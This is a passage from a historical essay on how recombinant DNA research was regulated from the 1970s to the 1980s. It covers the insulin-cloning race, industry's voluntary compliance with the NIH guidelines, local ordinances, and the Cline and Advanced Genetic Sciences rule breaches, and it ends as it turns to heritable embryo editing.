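Yi dates the insulin press conference to September 6, 1979. This must be a mistake, because he also writes that Lilly signed its contract after Genentech's success in September 1978. A history of interferon research, *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’*, dates the announcement to September 6, 1978. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* places the laboratory success in August 1978, and JDRF also places it that summer. Only Riggs (2020), in *Making, Cloning, and the Expression of Human Insulin Genes in Bacteria*, seems to support 1979, but he also dates the somatostatin result to 1978, although the team had published it in 1977. The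 scientific paper on insulin appeared in 1979, which may have caused the confusion.

Genentech probably gained several months by choosing a route with lighter restrictions, and those months may have decided the race. Riggs recalled that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan", and Yi argues that another group might have won if the Asilomar conference had never happened. The timing supports Yi's argument, since the NIH began to relax its rules for DNA from higher organisms in late 1978, just after Genentech had finished. But the other groups faced obstacles besides containment. In July 1978 Gilbert's team got bacteria to make rat proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, by joining its gene to the gene for a protein that the bacteria normally export. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Group Produces Insulin From Bacteria* reported three remaining problems: separating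 the insulin from the protein attached to it, producing more of it, and switching from rat to human insulin. A P4 laboratory would have helped only with the last.

### Gilbert at Porton Down

Gilbert's group had trouble finding a suitable laboratory even for the rat experiments. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had suspended some recombinant DNA work until early 1977. Harvard then had no finished P3 laboratory, and The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reported that Gilbert had spent the past year using MIT's.

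Walter Gilbert needed P4 containment to work with the human insulin gene, so in 1978 he took a small team to Porton Down, the British government's center for research on germ warfare. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he described a laboratory that the staff could sterilize completely if an alarm sounded. The team worked there for a month but failed to clone the gene.

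The scientists had gone to one of the most secure laboratories in the world to clone the human insulin gene, but they had cloned the rat gene again. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) explained that a dried speck of rat DNA on a glass tube or plate had apparently mixed with the human material while the scientists were preparing for the trip.

Gilbert probably went to Britain because it could offer him both a P4 laboratory and permission to use it, and he couldn't get the two together at home. The newspaper said that he went because British regulations were less stringent, but that is an odd way to describe working at Porton Down. The introduction to another interview, DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*, gives the recombinant DNA moratorium as the reason, but that had ended in 1975, and the guidelines were the obstacle. The same introduction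 says that he had only one chance. A contaminated sample ended the attempt at Porton Down, whereas in his own laboratory it would have delayed him by a few weeks.

### "Almost chic not to know the NIH rules"

The best-known evidence about attitudes at UCSF comes from the journalist Janet Hopson, who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory and wrote about it for *Smithsonian* magazine in 1977. Yi quotes her remark that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Hopson also described intense competition to clone the insulin gene.

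Hopson was in Boyer's laboratory at the right time and had no obvious reason to make the scientists look careless. But her words "seemed almost" show that she was describing an impression, and Ullrich and Goodman worked in a different laboratory. Her remark may show only that young scientists enjoyed sounding bored by paperwork. Thomas's case shows why contempt for the rules shouldn't be treated as evidence that somebody broke them.

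Other evidence suggests that the UCSF scientists took the rules seriously until following them might have meant losing the race. They waited for a better plasmid, by Rutter's account, and Ullrich didn't start until he heard that the NIH had approved one. Cook-Deegan blames the original mistake on confusion and haste. The NIH committee met four times a year, its office was badly understaffed, and universities often learned of decisions by telephone, while laboratories near the end of a race worked around the clock. This explains what happened in January well, but not why the work continued after February 4, when everyone at the meeting knew the rule. Hopson's remark fits those later weeks better, though simple reluctance to throw away a winning result would also explain them.

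Martin, the chairman of the biosafety committee, had another explanation for the bad feeling at UCSF. He told *Science* that "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab has tainted interpersonal relations". Yi notes that Boyer's decision to found Genentech strained his close collaboration with Goodman. These accounts are good evidence that commerce had divided colleagues who used to cooperate, but Martin did not say that anyone broke the rules for money.

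### A university breach and a compliant company

In the insulin race, a publicly funded university laboratory broke the guidelines, while the company found a way to work within them, even though the guidelines did not apply to research it funded itself. This seems to be the opposite of what we would expect if moving into companies made scientists less willing to accept restraint.

The university laboratory was arguably already partly commercial. On March 9, 1977, eight days after Gartland's warning, Goodman called Eli Lilly about the rat clone. On March 12 he met representatives of Genentech. According to his notes, they offered money for salaries and equipment, shares in the company and a consulting arrangement. The university had also agreed to give inventors half the net profits from their patents. The trial judge concluded that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the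 clones.

That may be true of what happened from March onward, but the timing doesn't support a commercial explanation for the whole breach. Ullrich began in January because of a misunderstanding, and the laboratory kept going after February 4, weeks before the first of these conversations. The prospect of being first to clone a mammalian gene was motive enough. Money better explains the secrecy that followed, because a patent application and a deal with a drug company both depended on having a clone that the group could admit to.

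Genentech's conduct also looks less principled than it first appears. Goodman telephoned the company again on March 15 and wrote in his notes: "Problem that in Boyer plasmid. Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." If the notes are accurate, the company knew about the breach six months before the public did, and it doesn't appear to have told the NIH. The inconvenience of P4 is also a more convincing motive than conscience for its choice of a synthetic gene. Yi writes that Boyer had seen breaches derail other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. The first reason can hardly refer to the UCSF breach, because Boyer arranged the City of Hope work in February, before anyone had destroyed any clones.

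So Genentech obeyed the rules when obeying them was also the fastest way to make insulin. The guidelines deserve credit for this, because they restricted a dangerous method without banning the product and so gave a company a reason to find a safer method. But this shows little about what Genentech would have done if compliance had meant coming second. Gilbert's group complied and came second. Gilbert waited for laboratories, borrowed one from MIT and took his team across the Atlantic, and by then he too had joined a company, Biogen.

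## Bringing company laboratories under the NIH guidelines, 1976 to 1983

Genentech could have ignored the NIH guidelines in its own laboratories without breaking any rule that applied to it. The NIH could enforce them only by suspending or withdrawing grants, so it could not enforce them against a company that paid for its own research.

Officials knew about this gap before they issued the guidelines. On June 2, 1976, three weeks beforehand, NIH director Donald Fredrickson met about thirty representatives of drug, chemical and other companies. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a study for Congress, reports that some of the companies were already working with recombinant DNA but hesitated to promise to follow the guidelines. They worried mainly about having to reveal commercial secrets.

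### The bills in Congress

Soon after the guidelines appeared, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to extend them to all recombinant DNA research. That October the government formed a committee of federal agencies, chaired by Fredrickson, to find out whether existing law allowed this. The committee looked at statutes on workplace safety, toxic substances, the transport of dangerous goods and the spread of disease. It concluded that these laws, even combined, did not clearly cover all such research, and that companies could go to court against any agency that tried to apply them more broadly. In March 1977 it recommended a new law.

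Kennedy sponsored the main bill in the Senate and Paul Rogers the main one in the House. Both bills got through committee but neither reached the floor, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for members of Congress.

The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this partly to a campaign by scientists, who objected most strongly to Kennedy's bill. They circulated new evidence, sometimes in draft form, that the research was safer than people had feared. The NIH had meanwhile broadened the membership of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) and spelled out its duties, which made a new law seem less urgent. The UCSF breach became public in September 1977, while Kennedy's bill was pending, but the bill still did not pass.

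University biologists thus helped to defeat the bills that would have put companies under the same rules as themselves. Some of the proposals before Congress would have required licenses for researchers and laboratories, which academics wanted to avoid for their own sake. They probably didn't intend to help companies, but the guidelines continued to bind only the university scientists, through their grants.

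In June 1978 Kennedy, Javits and four other senators wrote to Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, whose department included the NIH. They conceded that a law was unlikely to pass and asked him to do what he could with his existing powers. In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed a milder bill, which would only have required people not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on that either.

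### Stanford's patent as a lever

Stanford's patent application offered a way to bind companies to the NIH guidelines without a new law. In *Letter from Robert M. Rosenzweig to Donald S. Fredrickson*, Rosenzweig (1976), a Stanford vice president, asked for the NIH's views on the patent, which was dividing the university's faculty. Fredrickson then asked scientists, companies and others whether the government should attach safety conditions to such patents.

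The government's usual agreement let a university own inventions that came out of federal grants. The government could add a condition to that agreement requiring the university to license recombinant DNA patents only to companies that promised to follow the guidelines. A company that wanted to sell a product made with the patented method would need a license, and would then be bound by contract to the same safety rules as a university.

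Companies disliked compulsory rules, but most of those that replied found it acceptable to apply the guidelines through patent licenses. The National Institutes of Health's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) notes that these companies wanted the guidelines adapted to industry first, and that several regarded licensing as a temporary measure until Congress acted. The NIH concluded that the patent agreements were "not an adequate substitute" for legislation. In March 1978 Fredrickson told Stanford that he had recommended leaving these inventions under the existing patent agreements for the time being. The NIH did envisage in its analysis that licensees would comply with the containment standards in any work they did under a license.

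Patent licensing was a weak way to control research. The NIH itself said that patent law allowed anyone to use a patented invention for research without a license, so a company might experiment for years before it needed one. Stanford also did not obtain the patent until 1980, and it would then have had to enforce safety rules at companies that were paying it royalties.

### Voluntary review

Califano first hoped to use the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug. In December 1978 he directed it to take steps to require companies to show that they had followed the guidelines in developing any product that used recombinant DNA. Such a requirement would have given companies a strong reason to comply, but several commenters on the plan doubted that the FDA had legal authority over private research. Fredrickson and the FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy,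 drafted a voluntary procedure instead.

In May 1979 RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favor of making the guidelines mandatory for institutions without NIH funding. Califano continued with the voluntary plan anyway, and the NIH added it to the guidelines as Part VI in January 1980.

Under Part VI, a company set up an institutional biosafety committee like those at universities. The committee reviewed the company's projects, and the company registered them with the NIH. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public access to federal records, except for trade secrets, and companies could not be sure what that exception would cover. The scheme therefore let a company show its papers to an information officer at the NIH's parent department before filing them. If the officer thought the government would have to release the papers, the company got them back and could withhold the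 information as a trade secret, even if the department disagreed that it was one.

RAC also discussed companies' applications in private. Some members objected to closed meetings and refused to attend, so the committee reviewed commercial projects without their expertise.

The number of companies that took part in these years is uncertain. Johnson wrote in 1982 that most industries had decided to comply with the guidelines. But in 1988 GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress, reported that only about half the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a biosafety committee with the NIH. Those that had registered typically followed the guidelines more closely than public institutions did, especially in training staff and monitoring their health. The 1988 figure may understate participation in the early 1980s, because by 1988 the NIH had exempted most experiments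 and companies had less reason to register. Even so, these findings suggest that the scheme attracted careful companies and that the NIH learned little about the others through it.

The NIH could not penalize a company that broke the guidelines. Patricia King, a lawyer on RAC, told her colleagues in June 1980 that "voluntary compliance is the worst of all possible worlds". She thought the committee was endorsing projects it had no authority to control.

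The NIH had more power over commercial research when it was done on a campus. By 1980, if a university took NIH money for recombinant DNA work, all recombinant DNA work at that university had to follow the guidelines, whoever paid for it. The requirement did not apply to work the same professor did in a company's own building.

### The ten-liter limit

The guidelines prohibited anyone from growing more than ten liters of bacteria containing recombinant DNA unless the NIH made an exception. This limit mattered far more to companies than to universities, because ten liters is ample for most experiments but far too little for manufacturing a drug. To get an exception, a company had to satisfy the NIH that the inserted DNA was "rigorously characterized" and contained no harmful sequences.

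RAC began reviewing these applications in September 1979. At first companies had to describe their working practices and containment equipment. The NIH approved cultures of up to 750 liters on condition that its observers could inspect the plant, which they did at least once. A company also needed a new approval each time it increased the scale of a project, which many people in industry considered unnecessary. In April 1980 the NIH published recommendations for large-scale work, under which each company was to appoint a biological safety officer and monitor the health of employees whose work needed P3 containment.

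RAC relaxed its review in September 1980. After that, an application only had to name the containment level the company would use, and the company's own biosafety committee decided whether the plant met it. RAC members could still visit, but only to gather information.

Part of the reason was that RAC knew very little about factories, though it knew a lot about DNA. It had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, sixteen months after it began approving large cultures. Yih (1980) reports in *Recombinant DNA*, an article for the radical magazine *Science for the People*, that RAC passed a resolution disclaiming any judgment on whether large-scale production itself was safe, and accuses the committee of avoiding its responsibility. It seems fairer to say that RAC was admitting what it didn't know, but nobody else was ready to judge the safety of production. The official in charge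 of federal workplace safety estimated that her agency would need about two years to study the risks and decide on a policy.

### Cambridge and Biogen

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, could regulate company laboratories, which the NIH could not. Its council held a public hearing on recombinant DNA on June 23, 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* describes the crowds that filled City Hall. In July the council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months while a board of citizens studied the matter.

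On February 7, 1977, the Cambridge City Council voted nine to zero to make the NIH guidelines law in the city, with some additional precautions. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered "all recombinant DNA experiments", including privately funded ones. The city could fine a violator $200 a day, and its health commissioner could close the laboratory. A new city committee reviewed proposals and visited sites.

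A city could regulate a company whether or not the company received grants. Under the US Constitution, the states keep the powers they have not given to the federal government, including the power to protect health and safety, which they and their cities exercise. A laboratory in Cambridge therefore had to obey local safety law, much as a restaurant did. Congress could have passed a national law under its broad power to regulate commerce, but without one the NIH had no authority to give a company orders.

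Berkeley, where Cetus was based, also required private research to follow the guidelines. Princeton, Amherst and Emeryville, California, passed similar measures, and Maryland and New York made statewide rules.

In October 1980 Biogen, Walter Gilbert's company, announced plans for a building in Cambridge where it would do research and make products in limited quantities. McKibben (1980), in *The Gene-Splicers Return*, quoted its lawyer, Kenneth Novack, as saying that there was "a degree of predictability in dealing with Cambridge". The city had already debated recombinant DNA and decided to allow the research under an ordinance whose rules, according to Novack, Biogen already followed. But company officials hinted that they would go elsewhere if the council caused trouble, taking about 100 potential jobs with them.

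Alfred Vellucci, the councilor who had led the campaign against the research in 1976, argued that Biogen didn't have to follow the guidelines because it took no federal money. "They can just tell us to go to hell," he said in The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality, Cambridge Style* (1980). He was right about the NIH's rules but seems to have overlooked his own city's, which applied to every experiment in Cambridge. His argument was stronger for manufacturing, since an ordinance about experiments might not cover a factory. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council revived the citizens' board two weeks after Biogen's announcement to study this question.

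In April 1981 the council voted eight to one to extend the ordinance to large-scale commercial work. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, the ordinance required annual inspections and employee health checks, and companies had to help pay for enforcement staff. Vellucci cast the only opposing vote because he thought nobody should do such work in a crowded city. In March 1981 Biogen had said it would be happy to follow the guidelines, and it opened its laboratory in 1982. *From Controversy to Cure*, a journalist's account, reports that Vellucci attended the ribbon-cutting and said he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes".

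Towns near Cambridge copied its rules, so a company could not avoid them by building in one of those towns. The City of Newton, for example, explicitly included profit-making businesses in its rules. The historian Robin Scheffler says in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* that left-wing activists and populist mayors had asked for such rules earlier, but now the requests came from real estate developers and a trade group, the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council. Companies presumably preferred known requirements to a public fight over each new building.

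### Why companies complied

By 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment had found no evidence that companies were breaking the guidelines, but there was so little monitoring that violations could have gone unnoticed. It thought companies had good reasons to comply, the first of which was fear of lawsuits. If an engineered organism injured someone, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care, and a company that had ignored them would almost certainly lose on that point. The victim would still have to prove where the organism came from, which might be difficult, although some engineered organisms would be distinctive enough to trace to one company.

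Companies also had reason to fear that a scandal would persuade Congress to revive its bills. Complying was fairly cheap by comparison, because drug companies already took many of the recommended precautions to keep their products pure, and new companies could include the rest when they designed their buildings. Biogen also had a local reason to avoid bad publicity, since it needed the goodwill of the council and its neighbors before it could build.

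None of these reasons depends on peer esteem, and they suggest that a company would comply only while it had something to fear or gain. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that newer companies might take shortcuts because they had not lived through the period when legislation seemed inevitable. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology* reports that by the mid-1980s several companies had bypassed RAC and taken their proposals straight to the federal agencies with jurisdiction over their products. Those agencies had legal powers that RAC lacked, so this was not necessarily evasion, but it shows that companies did not feel bound to use RAC once another route suited them better.

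### Why the rules became looser

Companies may also have complied because the guidelines required less of them every year. The NIH greatly relaxed the requirements in 1978 and 1980. By the end of 1980, researchers could do about 85 per cent of permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment, and the NIH no longer registered or reviewed most of them. In July 1981 it exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, the weakened laboratory strain that about 80 per cent of studies used.

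Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, argues that evidence about safety does not explain this. Wright (2016) compares Britain and the United States in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* and concludes that governments and other powerful interests settled the issue without resolving the technical problems. Yih had made a similar accusation in 1980, that academic scientists and companies shared an interest in playing down the hazards to prevent regulation, however fiercely they competed over discoveries. Some leading academics, including Boyer at Genentech and Gilbert at Biogen, had large stakes in companies.

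There is some evidence of commercial pressure. The Office of Technology Assessment lists complaints that the rules put American companies at a disadvantage. For example, two European groups gained a head start of about a year while the guidelines prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus. An agency that wanted American biotechnology to succeed would have found such complaints hard to ignore.

But scientists also had good reasons to think they had overestimated the danger. Roy Curtiss, who had publicly pledged in 1974 to stop his own experiments, tested the K-12 strain of E. coli and told the NIH in 1977 that using it posed no danger to people. That June a group of infectious disease experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that nobody had substantiated the alleged hazards. Other experiments suggested that bacteria and higher organisms sometimes exchange genes in nature, which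 would make the technique less novel than it had seemed. By the mid-1980s Alexander Rich, a biologist at MIT, could point to at least 100,000 recombinant DNA experiments worldwide that had not made anyone even mildly ill.

The timing also counts against a purely commercial explanation. Curtiss and the Falmouth group reached their conclusions in 1977, when Genentech was a year old and Biogen did not exist. University scientists had reasons of their own to want looser rules, since they had to follow the rules and companies did not. In 1981 two academics, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed to RAC that the guidelines become a voluntary code with no penalties. RAC rejected this in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for a version by Susan Gottesman that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

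Wright's argument is more convincing for manufacturing than for laboratory research. Most of the reassuring evidence concerned K-12 and did not show how well a factory could contain hundreds of liters of bacteria or protect its workers. RAC nevertheless approved large cultures before it had a member who understood fermentation, and then stopped asking about the equipment. It may have been right that the risks were small, but it had less evidence for these decisions than for relaxing the laboratory rules.

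### Company managers as necessary parties

In 1974 Berg and his colleagues could direct their appeal almost entirely to the heads of university and institute laboratories. By 1983 Genentech, Biogen and the drug companies had their own scientists and laboratories, so any general restraint on recombinant DNA work also needed the agreement of company managers. Restraint in large-scale production depended almost entirely on the companies.

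A company's managers, rather than its scientists, decided whether to register a project or ask permission to grow more than ten liters of culture. The organizers of Asilomar had not sought any company's agreement, but by 1979 companies were applying to RAC.

University laboratories could still do the same experiments as the companies, so at this stage commercialization made an agreement harder by increasing the number of parties. As the concentration hypothesis predicts, a chief executive could bind everyone at the company, but most of the biologists who could do the work were still employed elsewhere.

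## Two rule breaches compared: Martin Cline in 1980 and Advanced Genetic Sciences in 1985

In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules on genetic engineering by treating two patients abroad with genetically altered cells before his university had approved the treatment. Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS), a biotechnology company in Oakland, California, also broke the rules in 1985, when it put engineered bacteria into trees on its roof before it had permission to release them outdoors. Cline answered to the NIH, which funded much of his research. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, oversaw AGS and could fine companies, a power the NIH lacked under its voluntary scheme for them.

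### Cline's treatments in Israel and Italy

Cline wanted to treat inherited disorders of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. He planned to take bone marrow cells from a patient, mix them with DNA that included a working hemoglobin gene, and put them back. In May 1979 he asked UCLA's human subjects committee, which had to approve experiments on people, to let him try this on patients with sickle cell disease.

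The committee took more than a year to decide. According to Cook-Deegan, Cline resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas secret from competitors. The committee let him reject direct rivals as reviewers, but all four experts it then consulted thought the experiment was premature. Cline had also promised to cut the DNA into fragments first, so that it would no longer count as recombinant and the university's biosafety committee would have no say.

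Cline went ahead before UCLA's committee had ruled on his proposal. On July 10 and 11, 1980, he treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel with thalassemia, a disease in which the body makes too little of one of the proteins in hemoglobin. On July 15 and 16 he treated a 16-year-old girl in Naples with the same disease. The committee rejected his proposal the next day.

The fullest official record is the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), a ruling by the body that heard disputes over federal health grants. According to the ruling, a hospital committee in Israel had approved a version of the experiment without recombinant DNA, and in Italy Cline had only the spoken approval of one senior doctor. He used recombinant DNA in both countries anyway and told the Israeli doctors by telephone after he got home. He later said that using recombinant DNA was more likely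 to work and no riskier for the patients. Cook-Deegan says that neither patient knew he had used it.

Cline's evidence came from mice. He had killed all of their bone marrow with radiation and then given them a drug that poisoned any cell without the new DNA, but the added gene worked only weakly and briefly. The patients received radiation only to their legs and were given no such drug. *Splicing Life*, a 1982 report by a presidential commission on bioethics, concluded that the treatment had apparently neither helped nor harmed them.

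Cline also seems to have known that he was treating patients too early. On June 27, 1980, less than two weeks before he treated the first patient, he applied to the NIH for a grant to study gene transfer in mice. He wrote in the application that he had left out human patients because any treatment would have to be designed after the results of the mouse experiments were known.

### How colleagues found out

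Rumors of gene therapy in Israel spread among hematologists that summer. W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist who hoped to do gene therapy himself, heard them and spoke to John Fletcher, a bioethicist at the NIH. Fletcher telephoned Cline at a hotel in Montreal and urged him to tell the NIH if the rumors were true. Cline denied them.

On September 8 the NIH office that oversaw human experiments wrote to UCLA's chancellor asking whether Cline had inserted DNA into human beings. Paul Jacobs, a reporter at the *Los Angeles Times*, published the story in October. Robin and Markle (2016) report in *…Let No One Split Asunder* that Thomas Maniatis, the biologist who had supplied the DNA, thought Jacobs had a source inside the NIH. Jacobs would not confirm this.

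Academic gossip therefore exposed Cline within two months, before he had published anything. Anderson was a competitor as well as a colleague, and rivalry may have made him more attentive. He also had reason to worry that a reckless first attempt would discredit the field. At UCSF in 1977, by contrast, fear of discrediting their field had given scientists a reason to keep quiet.

### What Cline lost

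UCLA acted first. In October 1980 it asked Cline to step down temporarily as chief of hematology and oncology while it investigated, according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980). He had resigned from that position by May 1981 but remained a professor.

The NIH took longer. Its director appointed a committee, which reported in May 1981 that Cline had violated both the federal rules on human subjects and the recombinant DNA guidelines. In January 1982 the NIH told UCLA that it would stop funding one of his grants after its first year, which cost him $162,283. It also required him to get its approval before starting any experiment on people or any recombinant DNA project covered by the guidelines. According to Cook-Deegan, for three years he had to give the report on his conduct to reviewers of his relevant proposals. Cline appealed the loss of the grant, complaining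 that UCLA's committee had been slow, inexpert and careless about confidentiality. He lost the appeal in August 1982.

The grant Cline lost was for mouse research and covered neither human treatment nor recombinant DNA. The Departmental Appeals Board's *GAB Decision 340* (1982) explains in its closing note that he had no grant for the forbidden work, so the NIH could only cut off funding for related research.

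Accounts differ on how many grants Cline lost. Cook-Deegan writes that the NIH terminated "several", and the Los Angeles Times' *More Labs Than Patients* says two. The appeals board wrote that the NIH withheld money from one grant and attached conditions to all the others. The board had the NIH's file, so its figure is probably right.

Other scientists criticized Cline publicly. Bob Williamson, a molecular geneticist at the University of London, wrote in *Nature* in 1982 that the experiments were "fundamentally unethical" because Cline's own work on mice gave no reason to hope they would help. Cline's reputation doesn't seem to have recovered. By 1987, according to *More Labs Than Patients*, gene therapy researchers feared that somebody would repeat his mistake and turn the public against them all. The field's professional society, ASGCT, lists the experiment as "a mis-step" in its *Timeline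 of Gene and Cell Therapy*.

This disapproval is hard to separate from the NIH's punishment of Cline, because scientists sat on both the committee that found the violations and the advisory council that recommended ending the grant. Only one council member voted against the recommendation, because he thought the penalty too harsh. Williamson could damage Cline's reputation by himself, but scientists needed the NIH's authority to take away Cline's grant.

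### Bacteria on an Oakland roof

AGS wanted to protect crops from frost. Some common bacteria that live on plants make a protein on which ice crystals form. The company deleted the gene for this protein and planned to spray the altered bacteria, which it called Frostban, on crops, hoping they would crowd out the ordinary kind. On November 14, 1985, EPA (1985) announced that it had given AGS permits for the first small field tests, which would treat 2,400 strawberry plants in Monterey County, California.

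In February 1986 the press revealed that AGS had already taken the bacteria outdoors. The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988) says that about a year earlier the company had injected them into roughly fifty fruit trees on the roof of its headquarters. AGS had used the results to get its permit, and the EPA established that the results came from the rooftop trees, not from authorized indoor tests.

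Two Los Angeles Times reports, *EPA Gives Genetics Firm Go-Ahead for Outdoor Bacteria Tests* (1986) and *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*, date the roof experiment to 1986. That can't be right, because AGS used the experiment's results to obtain a permit in November 1985.

AGS argued that it had released nothing because the bark kept the bacteria in. According to Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024), the EPA answered that the bacteria could leak out in sap and that insects feeding on it could spread them. John Bedbrook, the company's research director, told a House subcommittee that AGS should have notified the agency, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits*.

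### The fine and the permit

In March 1986 the EPA suspended the permit and proposed a fine of $20,000. It accused AGS of releasing the bacteria without approval and of deliberately making false statements in its application. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules* reported that the agency was telling the whole industry it was "not going to tolerate any infraction".

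The EPA later replaced the charge of falsification with one of failing to report the test conditions adequately, and reduced the fine to $13,000. It also dropped its claim that the bacteria had made the trees ill. Synapse says the agency found that AGS had intentionally falsified information, including evidence of a plant disease called canker, but this describes the original charge.

AGS repeated the tests indoors, and in September 1986 the EPA said it could go ahead outdoors if it found a site. Monterey County's ban on such experiments made finding one difficult. The roof experiment was only one reason for the ban. AGS had also not consulted local officials before proposing the field test, and the county had held a hearing on the field test that January, a month before the press revealed the roof experiment.

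The EPA reissued the permit in February 1987, and Contra Costa County agreed to host the trial. AGS sprayed its strawberries outside Brentwood on April 24, a few hours after vandals pulled up many of the plants. It began a second trial that December, with 17,500 plants.

There is little sign that other scientists punished anyone at AGS. Bedbrook was still its research director when he testified. When the EPA let the company proceed, AGS's president called the decision "confirmation of the integrity and quality of our research and scientific staff". Much of the pressure came from people outside science. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist whose foundation had sued to stop the field test, called the whole thing "a sham" in the Los Angeles Times article *EPA Will Probe Test of Bacteria Created in Lab*. The newspaper's editorial *Jumping the Spray Gun* (1986) described the bacteria as harmless but still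 criticized AGS for not seeking approval. Some analysts thought the controversy had frightened off investors.

### Steven Lindow's four-year wait

Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, followed the rules and waited longer than AGS did. He and his colleague Nickolas Panopoulos had made a similar bacterium and wanted to test it on potatoes near Tulelake, California. The NIH approved their experiment in April 1983. Rifkin's foundation and others sued that September, and in May 1984 a federal judge blocked the experiment because the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects.

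The EPA then reviewed the proposal and issued a permit in May 1986. Opponents went to a state court, which stopped the scientists two days before they were due to begin, and the university called off the test for that year. The scientists planted their potatoes on April 29, 1987. The Office of Technology Assessment says this was three days after AGS began, although the dates it gives are five days apart.

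AGS broke the rules but still got its bacteria into a field slightly before the university scientists who had followed them. Lindow's delay came mostly from lawsuits over how agencies had approved his experiment, and his good standing with the NIH could not protect him from those. The lawsuit against AGS's permit failed in March 1986. A company comparing the two histories might reasonably have feared litigation more than the fine.

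### The penalties side by side

| | Martin Cline | Advanced Genetic Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The NIH withheld $162,283 from one grant | The EPA imposed a $13,000 fine, down from $20,000 |
| Posts | He resigned as division chief but remained a professor | No known dismissals or resignations |
| Delay | He needed NIH approval for new human experiments and covered recombinant DNA projects | The permit was out of force for about 11 months; the field test began 17 months after the first approval |
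| Other scientists | They criticized him in print and recommended the NIH's penalties | They took little visible action |

Cline lost about twelve times as much money as AGS, but the sums are not really comparable, because his $162,283 was research funding and AGS had to pay its fine out of company funds. The delay probably hurt AGS more than the fine did, because a small company has to keep paying its staff while it waits to test its product. Opposition in Monterey County would have caused some of that delay anyway.

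The two cases differ more clearly in who could impose a penalty. Cline needed other scientists to approve his grants and respect his leadership of a division, so their low opinion of him had practical consequences. AGS needed a federal permit, a willing county and investors. Scientists' disapproval might have made it harder for the company to recruit, but the EPA could stop its field test regardless of what scientists thought.

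Cline's losses don't prove that universities are stricter than companies. The scientists who broke the NIH guidelines at UCSF, also a public university, in 1977 kept their jobs and grants. Cline had done something much worse. He experimented on two seriously ill people without telling them what he was giving them, while AGS put bacteria that were probably harmless under the bark of some trees. The rules also differed, because the pesticide law that the EPA was enforcing applied to AGS whether or not it took public money.

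A better comparison would be with a company physician who had done exactly what Cline did. Without federal funding, that physician would have had no NIH grant to lose. The Food and Drug Administration might still have had authority over the patients' informed consent. In a 1984 background paper on human gene therapy, the Office of Technology Assessment also expected private firms to seek the NIH's approval for such treatments even where its rules did not bind them.

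## Embryo-editing companies and the scientific societies' call for a moratorium

Martin Cline altered cells in his patients' bone marrow, and the patients could not have passed any change on to their children. Biologists can now alter the DNA of a human embryo. The embryo's cells copy the change as they divide, and some of them later form eggs or sperm, so future generations can inherit it. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on this heritable editing. By the end of October, two new American companies had announced plans to develop it.

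The usual tool is CRISPR, a molecular system that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. An embryologist would inject it into an egg during in vitro fertilization (IVF), and the cell would repair the cut, ideally by copying a corrected sequence. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes what can go wrong. CRISPR may cut in the wrong place, the repair may delete or garble DNA, and occasionally a whole chromosome disappears. CRISPR may also change some of the embryo's cells and miss others, a result called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result is weak evidence about the rest of the embryo.

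Two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, change DNA without cutting both strands. In June 2026, Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported base edits in early human embryos without detectable chromosome damage (Hurt, 2026, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*). Egli's team still called clinical use "premature", and their paper had not yet passed peer review.

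Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it without embryo editing, by testing several IVF embryos and implanting a healthy one. Testing is useless only when every embryo will inherit the disease, for example because both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year fit that description. India may have 200 such couples with the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands with sickle cell disease. Most scientific bodies think that a benefit to so few people doesn't justify the danger to their descendants, at least until editing is much safer.

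### The statements of 2015 and the birth of edited babies

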